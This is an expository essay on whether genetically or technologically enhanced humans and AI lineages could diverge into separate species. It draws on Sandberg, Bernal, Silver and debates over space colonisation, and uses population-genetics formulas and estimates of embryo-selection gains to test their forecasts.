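# Could enhanced humans and advanced machines evolve apart?

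## What it means for humans and machines to evolve apart

The possible divergence of humans and machines is a subject in futures studies, evolutionary biology and moral philosophy. It concerns what would happen if some people altered their genes, bodies or brains while artificial intelligence (AI) systems became more capable and less dependent on people. Some forecasters have predicted separate lines of descent, others a merger of people with machines, and others the replacement of people by the machines they created. Many of them use terms from evolutionary biology, which fit some of the technologies much better than others.

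In this literature, enhancement means changing a person's genes, body or brain to raise their abilities above the usual human range, rather than to treat a disease. A lineage is a series of generations in which each inherits traits from the one before. Its members may be organisms, copied minds or AI models.

The futures researcher Anders Sandberg covers most of the possibilities in a short essay for The Conversation about what humanity might become if it lasts a million years. He expects some people to use drugs, microchips and genetics to slow ageing and raise intelligence, and others to refuse on principle, even if the technology becomes as cheap as a mobile phone. Over many generations, or many upgrades, the most enhanced would become one or more "posthuman" species, while those who refused would declare themselves the real humans. Some people would leave biology altogether through brain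 emulation, a hypothetical technique for scanning a brain in cellular detail and running an equivalent network on a computer. AI systems not copied from any brain would exist alongside all of them. Sandberg thinks this kind of splitting is the most likely course, but he offers no model or probability to support that judgement.

### What natural selection requires

Sandberg says that a software mind can evolve through a software update. Biologists usually use "evolve" more narrowly. If an update changes every copy identically and at the same time, no variant outcompetes another, so natural selection has played no part.

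In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), points out that the third principle is stronger than necessary. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer brings any advantage. The conditions for evolution by natural selection are therefore variation, inheritance of the varying trait, and differential reproduction.

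Several of Godfrey-Smith's clarifications matter for technology. Variation need not be random and can even be deliberate, although selection then explains less of the outcome. Breeder selection, in which people choose which variants to copy, as with dogs and crops, also counts. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. Godfrey-Smith also quotes the biologist John Endler's stricter requirement that this resemblance be at least partly independent of the environment parents and offspring share.

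Speed matters as well as the number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism, A and B, which both reproduce by splitting in two. A does so after one day and B after two. Write l(x) for the chance of reaching age x, and m(x) for the number of offspring at that age. Each type then grows by a daily factor λ that solves

1 = Σ λ^(−x) · l(x) · m(x), summed over all ages x.

Type A multiplies by 2 each day, and type B by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Starting from one individual of each, there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days, although every parent of either type left exactly two offspring.

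### Four technologies against the conditions

In humans, the cells that will become eggs and sperm separate from the rest of the body early in life, as Godfrey-Smith notes in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). A gene edit to an adult's brain or muscle cells therefore ends with that adult. An edit to an early embryo can reach the future eggs or sperm and pass to children through ordinary reproduction. That provides variation and inheritance, but natural selection also requires differential reproduction. An edit that improves memory spreads by natural selection only if its carriers leave more surviving children, which better memory doesn't guarantee. The edit might still become common because parents keep buying it, but its spread would then be due to purchases rather than natural selection.

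A woman with a brain implant passes her genes to her daughter, but not the implant. A survey might still find that parents with implants tend to have children with implants, because the same families can afford the operation and live near the hospitals that perform it. If inheritance required only a correlation between parents and offspring, this would count. Endler's wording excludes it because the shared environment explains the whole resemblance.

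An institution could make implants recur in each generation, such as a health service that fits them at eighteen or a religious community that expects them. The group of people with implants could then last as long as the institution did, but if the institution closed, the trait would be gone within a lifetime. A daughter's device would also be built from the manufacturer's current design, not from the device in her mother's head. Godfrey-Smith's *Complex Life Cycles and the Evolutionary Process* (2016) treats reproduction as a combination of production and recurrence. Implants would have recurrence without production, because a similar object would appear in the next generation but the earlier object would not have made it.

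The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) how a human brain might be emulated on a computer. Technicians would slice preserved brain tissue and scan it with an array of microscopes. Software would reconstruct the three-dimensional network of neurons from the scans, and the builders would combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer would then run the emulation. Copying the finished mind might take minutes or hours, and every copy would start with all the original's skills and knowledge.

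A copy would therefore resemble its original more closely than any organism resembles its parent, and it would also inherit whatever the original had learned. Variation would be less certain, because selection has nothing to act on among exact copies until their experiences differ, somebody edits them, or scans of different people share the same limited hardware. Which of them left the most copies would depend on computing power, and therefore on whoever owned it.

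One objection is that copied software does not reproduce at all. The philosopher James Griesemer holds that true offspring grow from material parts of their parents, and a copied file contains no matter from the old one. Godfrey-Smith answers with retroviruses such as HIV, which plainly evolve even though the infected cell builds the new virus particles and the parent particle supplies only their form. The reply seems decisive on that point, but it also shows how much such entities rely on machinery that others maintain.

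Developers often fine-tune an existing AI model, which means training it further for a particular job. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. One of IBM's Granite models heads a family of 147 models over five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct descendants had descendants of their own, so reproduction in that family was unequal.

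Models in the same family also resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random changes would have the opposite effect, because two siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers push the children of a given model in the same direction. Licences also tended to change in one direction. They changed in about 15 per cent of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, and 84 per cent of those changes fitted a single ordering that ran broadly from restrictive to permissive.

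The study measured resemblance in the text that describes each model, such as its tags and documentation, not in the models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Software tools write some of this text automatically, so siblings may look alike partly because the same tool labelled them. Still, retrained models meet the test for evolution fairly well, because they vary, they have parents, and some leave far more descendants than others. At present, the selection is mostly done by people, as in breeding.

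### Why "species" is the wrong word for software

Sandberg calls his groups species. The best-known definition of a species is Ernst Mayr's, which Mallet (2020), in *Alternative views of biological species*, traces to the mid-twentieth century. Mayr defined a species as a set of populations whose members interbreed, or could, and which is reproductively isolated from other such sets, meaning that it cannot or does not produce fertile offspring with them. The opposite of reproductive isolation is gene flow, the movement of genes between populations through interbreeding. Geneticists can estimate how much gene flow will keep two groups from diverging.

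Separate species can still exchange genes. Mules, the textbook sterile hybrid, occasionally have foals, and the genomes of horses and donkeys carry traces of past gene exchange. Gao and Rieseberg (2020), in *While neither universally applicable nor practical operationally, the biological species concept*, describe two North American sunflowers that separated about 1.8 million years ago. The reproductive barriers between them are more than 99.999 per cent complete. Their populations are so large, however, that the predicted gene flow, less than one migrant per generation, is enough to leave each with a patchwork genome.

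Mallet therefore prefers to define species as genotypic clusters, which are populations that stay distinguishable at many separate genes, with few intermediates, even where they live side by side and sometimes interbreed. Butlin and Stankowski (2020) defend the older definition in *Is it time to abandon the biological species concept?* They argue that interbreeding between species cannot refute a concept as it might refute a hypothesis, and that a concept should be judged by whether it helps biologists make sense of nature. Gao and Rieseberg accept that a strict version of the concept is false but still use it for sexual organisms.

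If Sandberg's enhanced people and holdouts could have healthy children together but refused to marry each other, they would still be "potentially interbreeding", and on a strict reading of Mayr they would remain one species. If species are defined as clusters, the two groups might separate sooner, provided that the edits stayed together as a package. Every mixed marriage would start to break up the package. The holdouts' children would also have to keep refusing to marry enhanced people, and Sandberg gives no reason to expect that they would.

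Neither definition carries over to software. AI models do not mate, so a definition based on mating cannot apply to them, and Gao and Rieseberg already count asexual organisms among the known failures of Mayr's definition. The definition based on clusters seems more promising, but *Novel Approaches for Species Concepts and Delimitation in Polyploids and Hybrids* maintains that discrete clusters hardly form without sex. Biologists differ on this point, and Butlin and Stankowski allow for distinct groups among organisms that rarely reproduce sexually.

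Bacteria are perhaps the nearest living comparison. They pass genes between unrelated strains, and *Modelling bacterial speciation* reports that this has led some researchers to doubt that the word "species" means anything for them, although recognisable clusters do exist. Software mixes even more freely. Developers can merge two models, a practice that Laufer and colleagues liken to sexual reproduction and find to be rare, or train one model on another's output, however long ago the two lines parted. The test for clusters compares versions of the same genes, so it cannot be applied to a person and a language model, which have no genes in common, and calling them different species is true only in a trivial sense.

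### Separate paths without separate species

Three questions about inheritance, selection and upkeep are useful for judging whether machines are evolving apart from humans. The first is whether new systems take their traits mainly from earlier systems or from human writing, designs and instructions. The second is whether the systems that get copied are still the ones that people find useful. The third is whether the systems could keep themselves powered, repaired and supplied with chips if people stopped doing it.

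A lineage can have its own inheritance and still depend on another for its upkeep. A retrovirus has its own inheritance and selection pressures, which often work against its host, but it relies entirely on the host to sustain it. An AI lineage could in principle evolve separately in the same way while people still ran the power stations. It would then be vulnerable, as Sandberg observes of software minds, which vanish if anything disrupts their data centre. His holdouts would also have separate inheritance, but before long they would depend on machines for their upkeep. He compares them to the Amish, whose way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects, and he imagines their quiet villages maintained by unseen automation.

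### Divergence, merger and replacement

Divergence means that two or more lineages persist while less and less passes between them. In a merger, lineages that once reproduced separately begin to pass on their traits together. Mitochondria, for example, descend from free-living bacteria and have since lost most of their genes to the cell nucleus. Some biologists ask whether people and AI could likewise become one evolutionary individual, a unit on which selection acts as a whole. Replacement means that one lineage takes another's place, in numbers or in the work it does.

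Replacement need not involve anyone's death. In Godfrey-Smith's example, the slow-splitting type B multiplied thirty-two-fold in ten days and still fell from half of the population to 3 per cent. Software that copies itself in hours would likewise shrink the share of any biological population, even a thriving one, for as long as there was hardware to run it on. According to Bostrom, *Homo sapiens* could disappear either by dying out with no continuation or by turning into something else. If everyone chose emulation, a biologist would record an extinction, but the people concerned might feel that they had only moved from bodies to computers.

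Sandberg's forecast for the year one million includes all three outcomes at once. Enhanced people and holdouts have diverged. Software minds carry on human personalities in machine form, which is at least a kind of merger. Trillions of artificial minds fill data centres in the Sahara and in orbit around the Sun. They have replaced humans as the majority, but some people who look much like us still live on a planet that has largely returned to wilderness.

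### Ability, descent and values

A difference in ability does not determine whether two beings share a line of descent. If one of two sisters had an implant that let her outthink the other at everything, their children would still be ordinary cousins. An emulation of a person running at normal speed would have the same abilities, memories and personality as the original, but it would already be outside human biological descent.

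Values can diverge independently of descent. On its first day, that emulation would presumably care about everything its original cared about, while the two sisters might agree on nothing. Value drift is a gradual change in what a person or lineage cares about that it did not choose and might have rejected beforehand. It can happen with or without a split in descent. In Sandberg's sketch the disagreement comes first, since the holdouts begin as people who object to enhancement and become a separate population only because they keep objecting. He also thinks that if biological humans die out, leaving aside the immediate threats of the present, the most likely reason will be a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between them and the other posthuman species.

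## Bernal's 1929 forecast of a mechanised minority

Writers began to apply Darwin's theory to machines within a few years of its publication. In June 1863 the English author Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He described machines as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals, and regretted that he knew too little to sort them into genera and species. He wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He also wrote that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection had done for living things, which amounts to breeder selection applied to technology.

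Butler thought people were creating their own successors, and would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed, repair and build them, but he allowed that machines might one day reproduce by themselves. The letter is partly comic, with a passage on the courtship of steam engines, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine.

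In a second letter in 1865, Butler treated machines as extensions of the human body that could improve the people who used them. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces both ideas through later fiction and science, and places the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal closer to the second. Bernal expected some people to turn themselves into machines and the rest to stay as they were.

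### How a minority might break away

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal starts his forecast with a quarrel between "humanizers" and "mechanizers". Many people already hated mechanisation, and he admits feeling some distaste himself when he imagined the bodily changes he was proposing. One side might defeat the other, or the human race might split in two, an outcome he calls "di-morphism" and considers unexpected but not necessarily improbable.

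Bernal argued that evolution seldom transforms a whole population, and that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. But humanity had come to form virtually one society, and he knew of no case in which a new type had arisen from the middle of one. Past aristocracies had looked permanently separate and then fallen or been copied, he argued, because they differed only superficially from other people and were not moving further ahead. He thought scientists might be different in both respects.

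Bernal expected governments to rely increasingly on expert advice, until real power lay with advisory bodies of scientists. These bodies would keep people fed and comfortable, and use psychology to keep them docile while they believed themselves free. Meanwhile, a class of technicians and experts, perhaps ten per cent of the world's population, would adopt mechanised bodies and colonise space. Once they began to alter themselves, "an effective bar" would separate them from everyone else. Most people, prosperous and at peace, would regard them as useful fanatics and leave them alone. The public would understand what had happened too late to stop it, because the altered humans would already be leaving the Earth.

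Bernal gave "about an even chance" to this general scheme of transformation, "or something like it", but he gave no separate probability for the split. He gave no date for either and showed no calculation behind the figure.

### A stage of life or a line of descent

Bernal considered changing the hereditary material, but judged that this would be slow and limited by what flesh and blood can do, and that surgery would be quicker. He imagined an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons would house the brain in a short rigid cylinder, bathe it in fluid, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and connect its nerves to instruments. These might include eyes for infra-red and X-rays, and limbs that worked at a great distance.

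Bernal thought mechanisation might eventually become the normal last stage of life. A person would first spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry, love-making and perhaps having children. They would then go through an unpleasant period of surgery, which Bernal compared to an insect's chrysalis stage, and learn to use their new organs. He saw no reason why everyone should take the same form.

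This arrangement does not produce a separate biological lineage. People have any children during the ordinary stage of life, and, as with brain implants, the children inherit none of the alterations. Even if Bernal's bar stopped the altered from returning to ordinary life, the mechanised ten per cent would have to keep recruiting from people born like everyone else.

Bernal describes something closer to inheritance when he imagines linking the brains together. He reasons that if a nerve can drive an electrical device, one brain can also signal to another, and permanent connections could join several people into a compound mind. New members would replace those who died, but the group would keep the dead members' memories. It could last indefinitely and pass on what it had learned, although it would still need a supply of human brains.

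That need would end only when synthetic parts could take over from brain cells. Bernal expected humanity's biological heritage to dwindle gradually until the new life kept "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old". In this last step, people would carry out their own replacement. The machines in his forecast have no aims of their own, and people would let artificial life evolve freely only in experiments, so the forecast includes no mechanical successors like Butler's.

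### What held people together

Bernal took two objections to his own forecast seriously. The first was that science depended on the rest of the population. Laboratories had begun to resemble factories and needed large numbers of routine workers, while theory needed more first-class minds than any closed caste could supply. Nobody could tell from an infant or an ovum whether it would become a genius, so science had to rely on general education for recruits.

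The second was that scientists felt they belonged to humanity. Bernal observed that they resembled their neighbours apart from their work, and that no one would be more shocked than they would to hear that they were founding a new species. Even those who invented submarines or depth charges believed they were serving mankind. He thought a split was impossible as long as individual scientists felt this way.

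He nevertheless expected both forces to weaken. Scientific institutions would acquire large funds of their own, become almost independent states, and run experiments that outsiders could no longer judge. He thought this likelier under communism, because a capitalist state would not let a scientific corporation grow so rich and powerful. (SpaceX, a private American company that aims to settle Mars, seems to count against that prediction.) Scientists would come to identify with the progress of science more than with a class, a nation or the rest of humanity. The public, taught at school to rank scientific values above moral ones, would be less likely to object.

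This is a fair account of how solidarity might fade, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that science would stop needing recruits. Even a rich and independent institute would have to find talented people. That need would end only if someone learned to identify or produce genius at will, or if machines could do the laboratory work and much of the thinking. Bernal mentions the first as a condition but does not predict it, and he does not discuss the second.

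### Extinction or a human zoo

Bernal describes several possible outcomes. In the first, humanity changes as a whole, but "humanity" here means only "the humanity that counts" and excludes those "too stupid or too stubborn to change". If they are included, the same events could equally be described as scientists becoming a new species and leaving humanity behind.

In the second ending there is no room for both types. The altered would have to reduce the unaltered "in self-defense" to numbers too small to be a serious inconvenience. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, in which the unaltered are contented, docile and unable to interfere. Bernal never explains what the altered would be defending themselves against.

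In the third ending, which Bernal calls a very convenient solution, the mechanised minority would live in space and leave the Earth to the old mankind, whom they would regard with "a curious reverence". The planet might become "a human zoo", managed so skilfully that its inhabitants did not know they were being observed and experimented on. Bernal thought this should please both sides, since scientists would gain knowledge and humanists would have the good life on Earth.

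Bernal's human zoo would please the humanists only as long as they were deceived. Sandberg's holdouts live in villages maintained by unseen automation, but they at least know what they have refused. The zoo would also last only as long as its keepers revered the people in it. That reverence might fade, since Bernal himself believed that people who change come to want new things.

### How far away is far enough

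The third ending relies on distance to keep the two groups apart, but Bernal's early space colonies are hardly isolated. They are hollow globes about ten miles across, each with perhaps twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. They are in constant wireless contact with the Earth and each other, and people move between them all the time. Bernal still expected the globes to develop very differently, depending on how they were built and who settled them, and to compete for sunlight and asteroid material.

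The traffic he describes would prevent most genetic divergence. If only ten newcomers a year settled in a globe and had children there, there would be 250 migrants over a 25-year generation. Population geneticists' usual rule of thumb is that about one migrant per generation stops two populations from drifting far apart by chance. Strong selection, such as for bodies that cope with weightlessness, could still make the populations differ at particular genes.

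Bernal thought that conditions in space would by themselves cause ordinary evolutionary change. But a thousand years is only about forty human generations, and the surgeons he imagined could transform a settler in one lifetime. He expected space to favour the mechanised because a brain without most of its body would need far less oxygen, water and food. On his account, space would separate people mainly by giving them a reason to alter themselves.

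The table's signal time for Mars comes from the planetary scientist Ian Crawford in *Brightening the Skies* (2022), and its distances to the stars come from a 2018 Nautilus essay by the writer Phil Torres. The figures for journeys to the stars are based on Torres's example of a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light, far faster than any existing spacecraft.

| Destination | Signal, one way | Journey, one way |
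|---|---|---|
| Mars | up to about 20 minutes | roughly 6 to 9 months with present rockets |
| Epsilon Eridani | 10.5 years | 42 years |
| Gliese 674 | 14.8 years | 59 years |
| Gliese 581 | 20.4 years | 82 years |

A settler on Mars could ask someone on Earth a question and get an answer within the hour, but a settler at Gliese 581 would wait 41 years. The political scientist Daniel Deudney uses the term "effective distance" for the time it takes to communicate between two places. Crawford points out that by this measure the Solar System is smaller than the United States was in 1787. A message reaches Pluto in about five hours, whereas a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks.

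Effective distance applies to news, laws and ideas. Genes normally have to travel with people or frozen embryos, but the design for a gene edit can be sent as data and carried out in a laboratory at the other end. Settlers on Mars could therefore adopt every enhancement used on Earth almost as soon as people on Earth did, so a split between the two planets would have to come from politics or preference. Separation would be hard to avoid for settlers around another star.

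### Whether separation would lead to war

In *Dark Skies* (2020) Deudney argues that people should not colonise the Solar System, at least for several centuries. As Crawford summarises the book, colonies might fight over resources or turn asteroids into weapons, and settlers might evolve into post-human forms that have little in common with humanity and could even cause its extinction. Outside enemies might also push a government on Earth towards tyranny.

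Deudney also warns about germ warfare, in a passage quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), a review of his book. A germ lethal enough to wipe out the enemy may also kill the people who release it, which discourages its use while all sides are human. Once the sides have diverged biologically, that restraint disappears. The reviewer replies that smallpox in the Americas already showed how one population's disease can devastate another, and that the danger depends more on how quickly defences improve than on how far the groups have diverged.

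Torres, who drew on Deudney's book before its publication, describes a longer chain of events leading to war. New environments would produce new species, although Torres's Nautilus essay gives more weight to deliberate changes to bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too, until each species could no longer tell what the others intended and perhaps doubted whether they were conscious. Each would then arm to defend itself, and its neighbours would think it was preparing to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when both sides want peace.

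Neighbours on Earth can escape the dilemma by accepting a common government, but this would not work between space colonies if police took decades to arrive. Torres thinks deterrence would also fail, because a victim could not tell which of so many possible attackers to punish. In the journal *Futures*, Torres concluded that every second of delay in colonising space is desirable. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes this conclusion, then asks whether such pessimism is justified.

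The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres treats all distances alike. He argues that communication delays of minutes or hours are trivial, and that delays of years or decades resemble those of ancient empires, especially if people live longer. Only delays of millennia or more would have the effects Torres describes. He calls the idea that a Mars colony would lead to a new species and deadly conflict "unsupported, counterintuitive, and, frankly, naïve". He seems to be right about Mars, but his comparison with empires is generous, since letters crossed the Roman Empire in weeks or months. Ćirković also notes that most pathogens infect more than one species, with smallpox a rare exception among the great human diseases, so biological divergence would protect an attacker less than Deudney supposes.

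His other main argument is weaker. He says that aggression and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and that minds that no longer evolve that way would lose them. But the security dilemma requires only uncertainty about what the other side will do. In the same reply, Ćirković also argues that a machine bent on building spaceships would defeat one bent on making paperclips and leave more descendants, which would be natural selection among beings he expects to be free of it.

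Crawford agrees with Deudney that a lawless expansion into space would be dangerous, and proposes a federation. Each colony would belong from the start to an interplanetary government that guaranteed its citizens' rights and left local matters to local people. The United States grew from thirteen states to fifty this way, though it had one civil war. Deudney doubts that people who have not overcome international anarchy on Earth could do so in the harsher conditions of space.

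Crawford also acknowledges that a federation needs a sense of common identity, which the American colonists had before they wrote their constitution. Settlers from Earth could take it with them, but descendants with altered minds might not keep it, so the federation would have to be in place before the groups diverged. His comparison with 1787 also applies only within the Solar System, because a colony at Gliese 581 would learn of each new federal law twenty years after it was passed.

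## Silver's forecast of a genetically enhanced class

Bernal dismissed changes to heredity as slow and limited by what flesh can do. The Princeton geneticist Lee Silver based his forecast on such changes in *Remaking Eden* (1997). He expected parents to buy genes for their children, the children to marry others like themselves, and their descendants to become a separate species. This would not require surgery on adults or travel into space.

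### The GenRich and the Naturals

*It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998), an extract from the book, is set in Washington on 15 May 2350. Ten per cent of Americans are "GenRich". They carry synthetic genes, some inherited from their parents and some added by a clinic shortly after conception. Everyone else is a "Natural". The GenRich include athletes, scientists, businessmen and musicians, and each type descends from founders in the twenty-first century, such as a bright scientist who paid to have even brighter children.

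The GenRich run the economy, the media and the knowledge industry. Naturals work as labourers or in low-paid service jobs, and their underfunded schools teach only what those jobs require. Some Natural families were still buying their way into the upper class in the twenty-third century, but by 2350 hardly any can.

The classes separate socially first, as their children grow up apart and GenRich parents press their own not to dilute an expensive genetic inheritance. Then a survey of the few mixed couples finds that 90 per cent are infertile, mainly because their genes are incompatible. Scientists in the story predict that the two classes will be separate species by the end of the third millennium if enhancement keeps advancing at the same rate.

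Silver thought governments would be unable to prevent a genetically enhanced class from emerging. A nuclear weapon costs billions and needs materials that states control, whereas a fertility clinic is a small business that can open anywhere. Many countries now ban heritable editing, but Silver expected determined parents to get round any national law. He thought Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* was wrong to put the state in charge of breeding, because the demand for enhancement would come from couples who wanted their children to do well.

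Silver offered two precedents for such a large change. Humans and chimpanzees descended from a common ancestor over, by his estimate, a million generations, and breeders turned wolves into poodles and St Bernards within a hundred generations. His forecast allows about forty. The dog example also counts against him, because breeders controlled dogs' mating far more strictly than any parents could, and poodles and St Bernards can still have puppies together.

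### How much intermarriage would keep the classes together

In *Fear of a Eugenicist Planet*, the science writer Zimmer (2003) called the idea that the rich would create a new species "silly". A new species needs barriers to gene flow and a population large enough to survive inbreeding and bad luck. He wrote that on Earth this would require tens of thousands of people to have sex only with one another for centuries.

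Population genetics gives a way to check this. Whitlock and McCauley (1999), in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, explain the island model, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1931. Wright imagined many populations of equal size that exchange a few migrants in every generation. Chance makes the populations drift apart, migration mixes them again, and eventually the two effects balance at

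F_ST ≈ 1 / (4Nm + 1).

F_ST measures how far the populations differ. For a given gene variant, it is the variance in the variant's frequency across populations, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average frequency. It is 0 if every population has the variant at the same frequency, and 1 if, in each population, either all members have it or none do. N is the effective size of each population, which is the size of an idealised population that would undergo genetic drift at the same rate. It is usually smaller than the headcount. m is the fraction of each population that comes from outside in each generation.

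Suppose the enhanced class has an effective size of 10,000 and 1 per cent of its children have one parent from outside. Those children get half their genes from the outside parent, so m is 0.005. Nm is then 50, and F_ST is 1/201, or about 0.005. Geneticists have estimated F_ST at about 0.11 between Europeans and East Asians, who have children together without difficulty.

Whitlock and McCauley also give a formula for the number of generations needed to get halfway to the balance. The table applies both formulas to a class of the same size with different rates of intermarriage.

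| Children with one outside parent | m | Nm | Eventual F_ST | Time to get halfway, at 25 years a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 50 | 0.005 | 69 generations, about 1,700 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 5 | 0.05 | 660 generations, about 16,500 years |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.0002 | 2 | 0.11 | 1,540 generations, about 38,500 years |

Even if nobody ever married out, forty generations of drift would give the class a genetic distance of only about 0.002 from everyone else, roughly the figure for the Danes and the English. Ten per cent of Americans would have an effective population size far larger than 10,000, so they would drift even more slowly. Zimmer is therefore much too generous to Silver in saying "centuries", at least for unedited genes.

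Wright's model is crude. It assumes infinitely many populations already at equilibrium, whereas Silver describes two that separated recently. *Intergenic DNA sequences from the human X chromosome reveal high rates of global gene flow* reports that populations which split from a common ancestor can go on diverging slowly even when Nm is 3.3, so the rule of one migrant per generation is not strict. An Nm of 50 is still well above that level. The more serious problem is that the model excludes selection, and Silver's forecast is about selection by parents.

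### Edited genes and sterile couples

Whitlock and McCauley note that selection can dominate the differences between populations, especially when there is little migration. If every GenRich family buys a certain synthetic gene for its children and no Natural can afford it, F_ST for that gene will be close to 1, even if the rest of the genome mixes thoroughly. A child of a mixed marriage might inherit only some of the package, but the parents could pay a clinic to add the rest. Sandberg's enhanced people could keep their edits together in the same way.

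However, a Natural couple who came into money could use the same service to add the whole package to an embryo, and their child would be GenRich without any GenRich ancestors. In Silver's forecast, this movement between classes gradually stops as the genetic distance grows, but distance alone would not prevent a clinic from adding genes to an ordinary embryo. A rising price might prevent Naturals from using the service. If it did, the barrier between the classes would be money, and it would last only while prices stayed high.

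Sterility would be a firmer barrier. Silver mentions artificial chromosomes, which would let a clinic add many genes at once. Humans normally have 23 pairs of chromosomes. If a GenRich parent had a 24th pair and a Natural parent did not, their child would have 47 chromosomes, one of them without a partner. Chromosomes have to pair up when the body makes eggs or sperm, and an unpaired one may get lost or disrupt the process. Mules have an odd number, 63, and are nearly always sterile. But crosses between domestic horses, which have 64 chromosomes, and Przewalski's horses, which have 66, are fertile with 65, so an odd number does not always cause sterility.

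An extra chromosome would mainly reduce the fertility of the mixed couple's children, but in Silver's survey the couples themselves cannot conceive, which suggests that their embryos fail. Embryos can fail when a gene from one line works badly with a gene from the other, because the two have never had to function in the same body. Natural populations usually take a very long time to build up enough of these clashes to become separate species. Genetic engineers might produce such a clash in a single generation, either by accident or deliberately, if a company or a sect wanted to keep its customers or members apart.

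A clinic that could add a chromosome could probably also treat the infertility it caused in mixed couples. It might give the embryo the missing partner chromosome, or remove the extra one before conception. One member of every mixed couple in Silver's survey belongs to the richest tenth of the country, so many of these couples could presumably pay. Their infertility would be an obstacle to natural conception, as blocked fallopian tubes are today, and would create a lasting division only if the treatment were forbidden or the families did not want it.

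### How fast selection among embryos could work

Parents can already choose among embryos without editing them. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, and a laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo. It can calculate a polygenic score, which adds up many genetic variants and weights each by how strongly it was associated with a trait in a large study. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score to be implanted.

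The average gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = (expected maximum of n draws) × (spread of the score among siblings).

The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The size of that standard deviation depends on how much of the variation in the trait the score explains. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the score's variance among siblings is about half its variance among unrelated people. If the score explains a share r² of the variance in IQ, its standard deviation among siblings is therefore about 15 × √(r²/2) points.

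*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on the blog The Infinitesimal, estimates that a 2022 genetic score predicts IQ with an r² of 4.9 per cent. At that accuracy, predicted IQ has a spread of about 2.3 points among siblings, and choosing the best of ten embryos gives a gain of about 3.6 points. The post estimates that the same choice would give a gain of about 6 points with the best possible score of this type, which would have an r² of 14 per cent.

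Earlier estimates of the average gain from selecting the best of ten embryos ranged from about 3 to 11.5 IQ points. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings and calculated a gain of about 11.5. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an essay on Gwern.net, gives an upper bound of 9 points, based on evidence available in 2016 and 2017. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a real polygenic score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random, simulated the couples' embryos, and found an average gain of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the typical yield of one IVF cycle.

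Nearly all the disagreement comes from one number, as the formula shows when each estimate's assumption goes into it.

| Estimate | Variance in IQ that the score explains | Spread among siblings | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.2 points | 3.4 points (about 3 in their simulation) |
| A 2022 score | 4.9% | 2.3 points | 3.6 points |
| The Infinitesimal's upper bound | 14% | 4.0 points | 6.1 points |
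| Gwern.net's upper bound | 33% | 6.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied by their spread) | 7.5 points | 11.5 points |

More embryos would help less than a better polygenic score. Using a simplified formula, Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from choosing the best of ten. The exact expected maximum for a normal distribution puts the ratio at about 2.1, which is still a small improvement for 100 times as many embryos.

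Any one child's result could also differ widely from the average. In an optimistic example from the same study, the score explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ and all the remaining genetic influence is known from the parents. The chosen child of average parents would then have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95 per cent range from 88 to 125, and about a one in four chance of being below average. The researchers could check the method against real adults only for height, in 28 large families. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the top score was the tallest in only a quarter of those families.

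The laboratory lists several factors that would reduce the gain further. Scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because a score can pick up the effects of ancestry and the home parents provide. Scores also work considerably worse in people without European ancestry. Choosing for several traits at once weakens the selection on each. A higher score for IQ also tends to go with a higher genetic risk of anorexia and autism.

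A class that practised selection for generations could still pull ahead, because intermarriage restrains selection much less than it restrains drift. Suppose the class already led by 30 points, for genetic reasons, and 1 per cent of its children had an outside parent. Those children would lose 15 points on average, which would lower the average for the whole class by 0.15. Choosing the best of ten embryos with the 2022 score would add more than twenty times as much. (The gains would shrink over time, as selection used up the variation and the score lost accuracy in people unlike those it was built from.)

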